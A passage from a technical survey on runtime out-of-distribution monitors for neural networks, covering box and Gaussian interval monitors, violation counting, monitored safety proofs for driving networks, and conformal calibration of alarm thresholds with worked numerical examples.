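The count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large violation, but the distance does. Both scores can reduce false alarms, but neither detects the vector in the empty corner of the box, so they don't reduce the white space.

### The gain with independent neurons

In the earlier model with 512 independent neurons, each value is out of range with probability 0.002 on a familiar input and 0.01 on a novel one. Familiar inputs therefore have about one violation on average, and novel inputs about five.

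| Alarm at | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 violation (strict box) | 64% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 27% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8.5% | 89% |
| 4 or more | 2.0% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 58% |

A strict box can also reach a false alarm rate of 2%, but only by monitoring about 10 neurons instead of 512, and it then detects just 9.6% of novel inputs. Counting violations works far better because it uses evidence from all 512 neurons.

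Counting violations also changes the effect of adding neurons. A strict box over 2,048 such neurons flags 98% of familiar inputs, whereas a monitor that raises an alarm at ten or more violations flags about 1% of familiar inputs and more than 99% of novel ones. Adding informative neurons therefore helps when the monitor counts violations, provided that the neurons are independent and the threshold rises with their number.

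Part of the gain doesn't depend on independence. If the inputs are exchangeable, each neuron is out of range with probability at most 2/(n + 1), so a familiar input has at most 2d/(n + 1) violations on average. If the average is m, at most a share m/k of inputs can have k or more violations. The expected false alarm rate with a threshold of k is therefore at most

$$\frac{2d}{k(n+1)}$$

under any dependence between neurons. Raising the threshold from one to four cuts this limit to a quarter. For 512 neurons and a rate of 5%, about 5,120 training inputs per box are then enough, instead of 20,480.

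### How correlation erodes the gain

Suppose the 512 neurons form 64 independent groups of eight, and the neurons in each group always go out of range together. Familiar inputs still average one violation and novel inputs five, but the counts are multiples of eight. Any threshold from one to eight gives 12% false alarms and 47% detection. A threshold of nine requires violations in at least two groups, and gives 0.7% false alarms and 13% detection. The monitor has 64 independent pieces of evidence rather than 512, and no threshold gets close to the 2% false alarms and 75% detection of the case where all neurons are independent.

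Much weaker correlation also makes counting less accurate if it extends across the whole layer. Suppose some inputs are unusual on many neurons and others on hardly any, so that the violations of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.01. If the violation probability varies between inputs according to a beta distribution, a threshold of four now gives a false alarm rate of 9% and detects 49% of novel inputs. The threshold has to rise to ten to bring the false alarm rate back to 2%, and it then detects only 17% of novel inputs. This is still better than a strict box over about ten neurons, which would detect roughly 10% at the same false alarm rate.

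An engineer can test for this problem using only familiar inputs, by comparing the variance of the violation count with its average. The two are about equal if violations are rare and independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, the variance is six times the average.

Whether counting works better also depends on how violations are distributed across novel inputs. If every novel input breaks exactly one bound, a strict box detects all of them and a threshold of four detects none. In the earlier case where a strict box did worse than random alarms, one novel input in ten broke many bounds and the other nine broke none. A threshold of ten still misses those nine, but it reduces the false alarm rate from 64% to less than one in a million.

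### Why many small boxes need a count

Yahiaoui and colleagues use √n clusters by default, so each CIFAR-10 box is built from only about 71 images. Any given neuron is out of range on about 2.8% of new familiar images. The penultimate layer has 512 neurons, so a familiar image breaks about 14 bounds of its own cluster's box on average. If the neurons were independent, fewer than one familiar image in a million would stay within every bound.

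The number of violations can still be informative even though each of these small boxes has unreliable bounds. If neurons were independent, flagging images with 23 or more violations would give a false alarm rate of about 2%. It would also detect about 87% of novel images, even if they broke bounds only twice as often as familiar ones. A real threshold would be lower, because taking the minimum over all 70 boxes lowers the counts of both familiar and novel images.

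Counting takes somewhat more computation than a strict test, which can stop checking a box at the first violation. On CIFAR-100, computing the scores for the whole test set took 0.8 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for running the network.

### Benchmark results

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested a class-weighted score, which averages the counts for all classes, weighted by the network's class probabilities. If the network assigns an image a 60% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog, and the counts are 10 for cat and 30 for dog, the weighted count is 18. The table gives AUROC for the plain and the weighted count. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K are versions of ImageNet with 200 and 1,000 classes.

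| Training data | Far, plain | Far, weighted | Near, plain | Near, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.47% | 94.50% | 90.67% | 90.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.03% | 88.65% | 77.45% | 79.96% |
| ImageNet-200 | 91.52% | 94.83% | 79.91% | 83.58% |
| ImageNet-1K | 91.83% | 95.11% | 75.54% | 78.60% |

For far novelty, one of their scores had the highest AUROC in the main comparison on every dataset except ImageNet-1K. Near novelty was harder to detect, and their scores led only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the network's highest class probability, which uses no boxes, had a near-novelty AUROC of 80.27%.

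Weighting makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the network is usually confident, and helps most on ImageNet. Some of this gain probably comes from the network's uncertainty rather than from the boxes. An image that fits its predicted class perfectly can still get a high weighted count if the network also gives some probability to a class the image doesn't fit.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also have an impractically high false alarm rate. With novel images as the positive class, as in the paper's decision rule, the weighted count would have to flag 20% of familiar CIFAR-10 images to detect 95% of far novelty, and 34% to detect 95% of near novelty. On ImageNet-1K, it would have to flag 22% for far novelty and 66% for near novelty.

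In Yahiaoui and colleagues' averages for the convolutional networks, the unweighted count did better than the unweighted exceedance distance in five of eight comparisons. In two of the other three, the distance was better by 0.03 points or less. These results don't really support their statement that the distance is typically slightly stronger when neither is weighted.

Unlike the count, the distance adds up values measured on different scales. Before building the boxes, the method scales the penultimate layer's vector, and each layer's vectors of channel minima and maxima, to length 1. A typical value in a 512-value vector of length 1 is about 0.04 in size, while a channel's active fraction can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The distance therefore probably gives the active fractions much more weight than everything else. This would fit the distance's lead for far novelty on CIFAR-10 (95.15% against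 94.47%), where the active fraction was also the best single statistic.

The count gives every value the same weight, which may not be right. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest weighting each interval by its channel's importance to the prediction, but leave this to future work. Their experiments cover only image classification, and none of their tables includes a strict box, so they don't measure how much counting improves on one.

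### Intervals that leave out rare training values

Once a monitor tolerates some violations, its intervals no longer need to contain every training value. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each neuron's values within a class, and use the interval

$$[\mu - 2\sigma,\; \mu + 2\sigma]$$

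which contains about 95% of the values if they are normally distributed. Every neuron in range casts a vote for the input, and the monitor raises an alarm if there are too few votes. This is an exceedance count with narrower intervals.

Narrower intervals are especially useful when there are few neurons. Take the earlier example of 40 independent neurons with normally distributed values, where novel inputs have a standard deviation 30% larger:

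| Monitor | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict box | 7.7% | 47% |
| Strict box, widened by 10% | 2.8% | 27% |
| Intervals of ±2σ, alarm at 5 or more violations | 3.4% | 56% |

With full-range intervals, familiar inputs average only 0.08 violations and novel ones usually have none or one, so there is little to count. With ±2σ intervals, familiar inputs average 1.8 violations and novel ones average 5.0. Each violation is weaker evidence of novelty than it is with full-range intervals, but there are enough violations to compensate.

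Leaving out rare values also makes the limits more stable. With 71 normally distributed values, the recorded maximum typically varies by more than 0.4 standard deviations from one sample to the next, and the limit μ + 2σ by about 0.2. A single odd training image also widens the Gaussian interval less than the box's. If a neuron has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on a class but output zero on one of 6,000 images, the box's interval starts at zero. The Gaussian interval starts at 0.4, so it can flag a novel input that activates the neuron less than that.

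Hashemi and colleagues compared their Gaussian monitor with the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, using the same network designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They adjusted the number of votes required until both monitors had similar false alarm rates. The Gaussian monitor's detection rate was mostly comparable or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10, although it used no clusters. The monitors differ in both their intervals and their counting rules, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped. The team acknowledged that both monitors sometimes had low detection rates or high false alarm rates, which would be a problem in industrial use.

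Their "false alarm rate" is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of familiar inputs flagged. At the last layer they monitored on MNIST, the monitor detected 73.5% of novel images, with a false alarm rate of 6.4%. It therefore flagged 5% of familiar images if half the test images were novel, but 0.6% if a tenth were.

Neuron activations often aren't normally distributed, particularly after a ReLU. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend using Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees that at least 75% of the values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and at least 89% within three, compared with 95% and 99.7% for a normal distribution. This guarantee is too weak to set the limits of a strict box, since covering 99.7% of any distribution would take an interval of about 18 standard deviations on each side. Normality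 matters less for a count, because the engineer can set the threshold from the counts of held-out familiar inputs.

Quantiles avoid the assumption. *RangeAD* (2026) sets the ends of each neuron's interval at the 1% or 0.1% quantiles of its training values and uses the number of neurons outside their intervals as the anomaly score. If it cuts off 1% at each end, a familiar input has about 10 violations over 512 neurons, whatever the distributions look like. Estimating a 0.1% quantile takes at least about 1,000 inputs, so the 0.1% setting would not suit a cluster of 71 inputs.

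A single Gaussian interval can also be looser than a box. Suppose half the inputs of a class give a neuron values near 0.2 and the other half give values near 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The whole class has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the interval runs from −0.11 to 1.11 and includes practically every recorded value, as well as the gap between the two groups. With a separate interval for each group, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9, the monitor can flag a value of 0.5.

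Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches for a similar reason. Their monitor clusters the vectors as a box monitor does, but uses intervals that cover 95% of the values and counts votes. They set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified inputs pass. If new inputs are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, the false alarm rate is about 10%, which is high for a system that processes many images per second. In the 40-neuron example, a threshold of four violations has a similar false alarm rate (11%) and detects 75% of novel inputs.

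### What an alarm still guarantees

Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that when a strict pattern monitor reports an unseen pattern, the report is "always genuine", so none of the training inputs used to build the region can set off an alarm. They argued that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. Claims about probabilities depend on test data, and a self-driving car's test data will very likely differ from what it meets on the road.

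Counting violations keeps this guarantee if the intervals still cover the full recorded range. An alarm at four violations means that at least four values lie outside their intervals in every box of the predicted class, while an alarm under the strict rule means only that at least one value does in each box.

With trimmed or Gaussian intervals, a flagged value may well have occurred in training, so an alarm no longer guarantees that the input differs from every training image. Class weighting loses this guarantee too, because a training image with no violations for its own class can still get a high score from the other classes. An engineer who wants to use trimmed intervals could also store the recorded minimum and maximum, which means keeping four numbers per neuron instead of two. The monitor could then report, with each alarm, which values were outside the range seen in training.

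The guarantee concerns only the training record, so a flag doesn't imply that the input is novel or the prediction wrong. The network correctly classified about 68% of the MNIST images that the 2018 monitor flagged at a Hamming radius of 2. A strict box that flags 64% of familiar inputs still satisfies the guarantee. With either design, engineers need test data to estimate how often the monitor raises false alarms or misses novel inputs.

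The larger loss is a weaker guarantee about accepted inputs. If a strict box accepts a vector, every value in it lies within the recorded range. A monitor that tolerates three violations does not limit the value of any particular neuron, because any three neurons may take arbitrarily large values.

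## What changes when the monitored region is also an assumption in a safety proof?

An engineer can build on a strict box's guarantee by proving that the network's later layers behave safely for every vector in the box. The proof assumes that the feature vector is in the box, and the monitor checks this assumption on every input while the system runs.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed this arrangement in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for networks that turn a camera image directly into a few numbers for a car's controller, such as the next point to drive towards. A typical requirement is that the network never outputs a hard left turn when the road bends sharply right. This is hard to prove because nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on millions of pixel values, and the network is too large for existing proof tools.

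### How the proof and the monitor fit together

The method avoids both problems by starting at a layer close to the output.

1. People label training images by whether the road bends right. The engineer trains a small extra network, the characterizer, to predict these labels from the feature vectors of the chosen layer.
2. The engineer builds one box S around the feature vectors of the whole training set.
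3. The engineer writes the unsafe outputs as linear inequalities. A solver then searches S for a vector that the characterizer classifies as a right bend and for which the later layers give an unsafe output.
4. If the solver proves that no such vector exists, the engineer deploys the network with a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a feature vector is outside S.

Let h(v) = 1 mean that the characterizer reports a right bend, let g(v) be the output of the later layers, and let U be the set of unsafe outputs. The solver has then proved that

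$$\text{for every } v \in S: \quad h(v) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; g(v) \notin U$$

This statement doesn't mention images, so the solver never has to analyse the earlier layers.

The engineer could do without the monitor by computing a region that contains every vector the network could produce. But that region also includes vectors from images no camera would record, such as images without texture. According to Cheng and colleagues, a proof that starts from all possible pixel values always runs into such counterexamples, and experts reject them as unrealistic. Bounds recorded from real data exclude many of these vectors, but a new input may produce a vector outside the bounds.

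The proof also leaves out any right bend that the characterizer fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability of such an input and state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. The guarantee can sound stronger than it is because γ is a share of all inputs, not just right bends. If 10% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses 5% of those, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof leaves out one right bend in 20.

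### The Audi case study

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a network that Audi developed as a standby system, using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved, under the monitored assumption, that the network can't suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and suspected that this was due to a limitation of the network itself. The proof may also have failed because the box contains unsafe vectors that no real image produces.

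For some properties, training didn't produce a useful characterizer. A classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that wasn't needed to compute the output. Choosing a later layer leaves less of the network to analyse, but that layer may no longer encode the property that the proof is about.

The paper doesn't report how often the monitor raised an alarm, so the case study shows only one side of the trade-off.

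### Why a coarser region is harder to prove safe

A proof for a large region also covers every smaller region inside it, so enlarging the region to reduce false alarms can only make the proof harder. Empty space inside a box also matters more for a proof than for ordinary monitoring. An ordinary monitor misses a novel input only if that input lands in the empty space, but the proof fails if the space contains even one unsafe vector, including one that no image can produce.

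Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 100 neurons, each with a weight of 0.1. On familiar inputs the neurons are independent and their values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of the output is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{100/3} \approx 0.58$$

but the box allows outputs up to ±10, because it contains the corners where all the neurons are at 1 or all at −1. If outputs beyond ±3 are unsafe, only about one familiar input in seven million produces an unsafe output, and the proof still fails. The gap widens as the number of neurons d grows. The largest output the box allows is √(3d) standard deviations from the average, which is about 17 for 100 neurons and 39 for 512.

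Shrinking the box is impractical. With equal weights, the best way to prove a tighter limit is to shrink every interval equally.

| Output limit to prove | Interval for each neuron | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | [−1, 1] | 0% |
| ±9.9 | [−0.99, 0.99] | 63% |
| ±9 | [−0.9, 0.9] | 99.997% |
| ±3 | [−0.3, 0.3] | practically 100% |

An engineer could instead check the output at runtime and reject anything beyond ±3, which needs no box or proof. In the car, the characterizer would run alongside the network, and the system would reject a hard left whenever the characterizer reported a right bend. The advantage of a proof is that it gives information before deployment. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, point out that runtime checks alone don't show which inputs a system already handles safely and which need intervention. But this advantage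 is small if the monitor raises alarms so often that the proof rarely applies.

### Limits on pairs of neurons

Cheng and colleagues found that recording each neuron's minimum and maximum was often not enough. In some cases they also recorded the minimum and maximum difference between adjacent neurons.

If the weights in the example instead alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, and adjacent neurons never differ by more than 0.1 on familiar inputs, the box alone still allows outputs up to ±10. But the output is now a sum of 50 differences between adjacent neurons, each multiplied by 0.1, so the difference limits reduce the bound to 0.1 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.5.

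Difference limits don't help in the original example, because all differences are zero in the corner where every neuron is at 1. Limits on the sums of pairs, which an octagon also includes, hardly help either. With 10,000 training inputs, the highest recorded sum of two independent neurons is about 1.975 on average, so limits on 50 such pairs still allow an output of about 9.9. Limits on pairs are therefore useful mainly when neurons are correlated and the weights cancel what they have in common.

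The earlier counting argument bounds the expected false-alarm rate by the number of limits divided by n + 1. With 100 neurons and 10,000 training inputs, the bound is 2% for the box and 4% with adjacent differences added. A full octagon has 20,000 limits, too many for the bound to guarantee anything. Cheng and colleagues note that standard software computes adjacent differences quickly, but the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. Choosing the most correlated pairs instead would give the same bound and probably make the proof easier.

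The monitor must not accept any vector that the proof doesn't cover. If the engineer widens the box, the proof has to hold for the wider box. If the monitor tolerates even one out-of-range value, the output in the linear example becomes unbounded. Counting violations is therefore mostly unsuitable here unless something else limits the values.

### Two meanings of a miss

A strict monitor detects every violation of the proof's assumption because it flags every vector outside S, but it can still miss novel inputs. Suppose snow hides a right bend, and the image's feature vector resembles that of a straight road. The vector is inside S, the characterizer doesn't report a bend, and the network suggests driving straight ahead. The car then leaves the road even though the proved statement is still true.

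The proof connects the feature vector to the output, but it doesn't show that the feature vector represents the scene correctly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses *perception contracts*, which address this link by relating what the system perceives to its true state. With such a contract, engineers can prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. However, the perception system and its dependence on the environment are so complex that engineers can only use data to check whether the system satisfies the contract.

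Better novelty detection wouldn't show that perception is correct either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) compares novelty detection in feature space with classification accuracy on radar images, and concludes that novelty detection can't substitute for classification accuracy.

### What the system has during an alarm

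During an alarm, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the network's output. The system needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the proof, such as a second perception system or a cautious manoeuvre. It may need this fallback often. At 30 images per second, a false alarm rate of 2% means one false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average, although alarms on successive images would probably cluster.

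The fallback also needs time to act. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a safety certificate for all the states a system could soon reach, and warns before the system enters a region where the certificate is invalid. An activation monitor gives no advance warning, because it reacts only after an input outside the monitored region has arrived.

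Engineers can also use alarms to extend the proof later. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, did this with a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track. They recorded a box with some margin, drove the car, and enlarged the box whenever an image fell outside it. If the values from the enlarged box fall back within the old proof's bounds after a few layers, the rest of that proof still applies. Reusing the proof this way took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. Enlarging the box makes sense only if the network handled the flagged images correctly, because otherwise it removes the alarm without fixing the error.

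### Later results on proofs and alarms

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) finds simple rules about neuron values and tries to prove that any input satisfying a rule gets a certain class. It reports both the result of the proof and the share of test images that each rule covers. On an MNIST network, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covered 78% of the test images of that digit, so a monitor based on it would flag about 22% of them. A monitor that accepted only inputs covered by the proof would flag more, because the proof applies only within a box around the training images that satisfy the rule. The rule's layer has ten neurons, one per digit, so it is probably the output layer, which would leave the solver little of the network to analyse.

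A rule for the digit 2, on a hidden layer of 32 neurons, did worse on both counts. It covered only 18% of test images, and after 20 minutes the solver had ruled out six of the nine other digits. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, eventually to a single training input. The proof is then certain to succeed, but a monitor using that region would flag almost every input.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a ResNet-18 with 512 features in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). They tested requirements such as "if the network predicts a truck, the image shows wheels more strongly than ears". Smaller boxes violated the requirements less, but the boxes with no violations contained only one image each. With about 2,100 training images per class, the formula for independent neurons gives an expected false alarm rate of 22%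 to 39% for one box per class, depending on whether the features have a floor at zero. Splitting a class into 11 equal boxes, the number they used for trucks, would raise the rate to at least 93%.

Corsi and colleagues design the network so that the assumption doesn't need monitoring. A large model processes images and instructions and passes a short vector to a small safety module, which also reads sensors such as distance scanners. A mathematical function keeps every value in the vector between −1 and 1, the range the proof assumes. The proof covers only the small module. Where the proof fails, a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions.

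| Simulated task | Input space proved safe | Steps with a replaced action | Success rate without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

No safety violations occurred with the shield in any of these tasks, but the guarantee is statistical: the method aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the region it certifies is unsafe. The shield leaves safe actions unchanged even outside the certified region, so the share of steps outside that region, which would be the alarm rate, could be much higher than the replacement rate. Rare interventions can still reduce performance. The pretrained robot model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points although the shield replaced only about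 one action in 90.

This design also avoids part of the perception problem, because the safety requirements depend on measured distances and positions rather than on the large model's interpretation of the image. The proof holds even if that interpretation is wrong, as long as the sensors work correctly. But the proof can't cover requirements that depend on recognising objects, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table.

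## How is a setting chosen and tested before use?

An engineer has to choose a layer, a set of neurons, a number of clusters and a margin before knowing which novel inputs the system will meet. The usual approach is to try many combinations on the data at hand, but the winner may suit that data and little else. A careful procedure guards against this:

1. Split the familiar data into four parts, for building the region, tuning, calibrating the alarm threshold and the final test. Collect several kinds of novel input, and keep some of them out of the tuning.
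2. Decide how many false alarms the system can tolerate.
3. Build the candidate monitors, adjust each to that false alarm rate on the tuning data, and pick the one that detects the most novel inputs.
4. Set the winner's threshold on the calibration data.
5. Run it once on the test data, including the kinds of novelty held back.

### Splitting the data

A strict box never flags the inputs used to build it, so those inputs can't measure false alarms. The tuning data can't give a fair estimate of performance either, because luck usually raises the best setting's score. Suppose 50 settings all have a true detection rate of 60%, and the engineer tries each on 100 novel images. If their errors were independent, the best one would appear to detect about 71%.

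The split should also keep related inputs together. Two photographs of the same runway are so similar that putting one in the building set and the other in the test set would make the monitor look better than it is. Dario and colleagues therefore divided their landing images by runway, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 for testing.

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, argue against tuning on novel inputs because nobody knows in advance what a deployed network will see. They chose every threshold from the training data alone. That is a fair standard for comparing published methods, but an engineer who expects fog has good reason to tune on fog, as long as the final test also includes other conditions.

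### How many false alarms are tolerable?

The 2018 pattern monitor for MNIST flagged 0.6% of images at a Hamming radius of 2. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 frames a second would produce about 650 flagged frames an hour out of 108,000. Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would cut this to one alarm in about 43 hours if frames were independent, but successive frames look alike, so the reduction would be much smaller.

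The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare novel inputs are. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs are novel. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the novel inputs and 999 of the familiar ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%, although in practice it would fall as the engineer lowered the false alarm rate.

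| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour at 30 frames a second | Genuine share of alarms, if 1 input in 1,000 is novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 0.6% | 650 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 90% |

### Comparing candidates at the same rate

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates the search for a setting. The tool includes 19 monitors and tries parameter settings for them at random, on a grid or by following the gradient. It evaluates each setting on a validation set separate from the test set. The user specifies the kinds of novelty to detect and a minimum accuracy on familiar inputs. In the experiments, a run took between two minutes and almost five hours.

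In one experiment with a network trained on MNIST, the tool tuned four monitors to detect photographs from CIFAR-10 while accepting at least 70% of digits. Energy and ODIN are detectors that score the network's outputs.

| Monitor | Digits flagged (false alarms) | Photographs | Textures | Noisy digits | Blurred digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian intervals | 28.9% | 99% | 99% | 28.6% | 20.1% |
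| Box | 9.1% | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Energy | 3.3% | 17% | 23% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| ODIN | 16.9% | 2% | 1% | 19.1% | 18.2% |

The Gaussian monitor looks by far the best, but it raised nearly nine times as many false alarms as Energy. Because the 70% was only a minimum, the monitors ended up with very different false alarm rates, so the table can't show which is better at any given rate.

In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) avoided this by setting every threshold so that 90% of correctly classified familiar images passed. They counted an image as a target only if the network got it wrong. The table gives the detection rates for a CIFAR-10 network. A multivariate monitor fits one normal distribution to all the neurons together, including their correlations.

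| Monitor | Misclassified familiar images | Traffic signs | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, second-to-last hidden layer | 10.8% | 19% | 4% |
| Intervals, last hidden layer | 5.2% | 19% | 4% |
| Intervals, last hidden layer, 3 clusters | 21.7% | 39% | 15% |
| The same, with a quarter of the neurons | 19.6% | 36% | 21% |
| Multivariate, last hidden layer | 24.2% | 57% | 12% |
| Multivariate, last hidden layer, 3 clusters | 16.2% | 43% | 8% |

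Clustering helped the intervals but hurt the multivariate monitor, so an engineer who chooses the number of clusters before the type of region could easily miss the best combination. Dropping three quarters of the neurons hurt performance only slightly. Several entries are below 10%, the share of correct predictions that the monitors were allowed to flag. Unless ties in the vote count kept the actual false alarm rate well below 10%, those monitors did worse than random alarms.

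A monitor that is too fine raises no alarms on its building data but many on the tuning data, and it detects nearly every kind of novelty. One that is too coarse stays quiet everywhere, even on inputs that plainly differ from the training classes. The box monitor that Azeem and colleagues tuned had both faults, since it flagged 9% of digits and none of the photographs. Enlarging such a box can't add detections, and shrinking it would raise even more false alarms, so the engineer should first try another layer or a graded score. (The tool searched at random here, and may simply have missed a better setting.)

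### What AUROC hides

AUROC summarises a monitor over all possible thresholds, including ones with false alarm rates of 30% or 50% that nobody would use. Consider two monitors:

- Monitor A gives 90% of novel inputs a higher score than any familiar input, and scores the other 10% just like familiar ones.
- Monitor B spreads the scores of all novel inputs evenly over the range of the top tenth of familiar inputs.

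Monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 95%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A detects 90% of novel inputs and B detects 10%. If one input in 1,000 is novel, about 8% of A's alarms are genuine, compared with 1% of B's. AUROC doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are, so it doesn't measure the share of alarms that are genuine.

AUROC requires a graded score, but a strict box gives only a yes or a no, so Azeem and colleagues left the box monitor out of their AUROC comparison. Either the smallest enlargement factor at which the box would accept an input or the exceedance count would provide such a score.

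It also helps to check whether a higher score means a more or less unusual input. One comparison lists an AUROC of 6% for the Gaussian monitor on CIFAR-10 photographs. But this monitor detects 99% of the photographs with 28.9% false alarms, which requires an AUROC of at least 70%, so the comparison probably has the score's direction reversed.

### Calibrating the threshold

Once the engineer has picked a graded score, split conformal prediction gives a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses it to set a novelty threshold. Compute the scores of m familiar inputs that played no part in building or tuning, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the one in position

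$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the tolerable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is above this value. By the same ranking argument as for a single neuron's range, a new familiar input that is exchangeable with the calibration inputs lands above position k with probability at most (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which is no more than α.

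With m = 1,000 and α = 1%, k is 991, so an input sets off an alarm if its score is above the tenth-highest calibration score. Calibration sets only one limit from the data, however many neurons are monitored, so 99 inputs are enough for a rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. A strict box over 512 two-sided neurons needs about 102,400 inputs per class for a rate of 1%.

Because many inputs tie on the number of violations, the rule can flag fewer familiar inputs than the engineer allows. In the earlier model with 512 independent neurons, an alarm at four violations flags 2.0% of familiar inputs and an alarm at five flags 0.4%. An engineer who asks for 1% therefore gets 0.4%, and the monitor misses some inputs it would have detected at 1%.

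The guarantee is also an average over all classes. With ten classes, one could have a false alarm rate of 10% while the other nine have no false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this, but each class then needs its own calibration inputs.

Chance in the choice of calibration inputs matters too. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, demonstrated this with over 530,000 images of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate on each, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The rates varied around 10%, closely following the distribution that theory predicts, which is

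$$\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; m+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (m+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

For 10,000 inputs and a target of 10%, the standard deviation of the actual rate is only 0.3 percentage points. For 1,000 inputs and a target of 1%, the actual rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) reports that a threshold calibrated for a 4% error rate produced an actual rate of 4.4%.

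A stricter threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% requires allowing only four calibration scores above the threshold instead of nine, which halves the expected rate to 0.5%. This guarantee requires at least 299 calibration inputs.

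### Why calibration can't limit misses

A monitor that gave every input a random score would satisfy the same guarantee but detect only a fraction α of novel inputs. Collecting more familiar data wouldn't help, because all the novel inputs could fall inside whatever region a monitor accepts, and familiar data can't show whether they do.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best detector in its family as its training data grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration. They proved that if any combination is possible, detection isn't learnable for any family that offers more than one way to separate familiar from novel inputs. This is because the same input may be familiar in some cases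 and novel in others, so the best decision about it depends on how common novel inputs are, which can't be learned from the training data.

Even without such overlap, detection isn't learnable if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and includes a detector that accepts infinitely many inputs. A fixed number of boxes over continuous neuron values meets all three conditions. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so switching to a graded score doesn't avoid the problem.

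Detection can become learnable under stronger assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, learnability under the theorem requires a single detector that does nearly as well as possible on familiar inputs and on every kind of novel input at once. Fang and colleagues consider this plausible when novel images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that no one should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

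Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic. They show that several become positive under non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies can't use it to bound the miss rate.

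Engineers can limit the miss rate for a known hazard when they have examples of it for calibration. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for a camera-based alarm, using examples of fire and smoke. An engineer could similarly calibrate an activation monitor on images of snow to limit how often it misses snow, but that limit would not apply to floods.

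### Video and changing conditions

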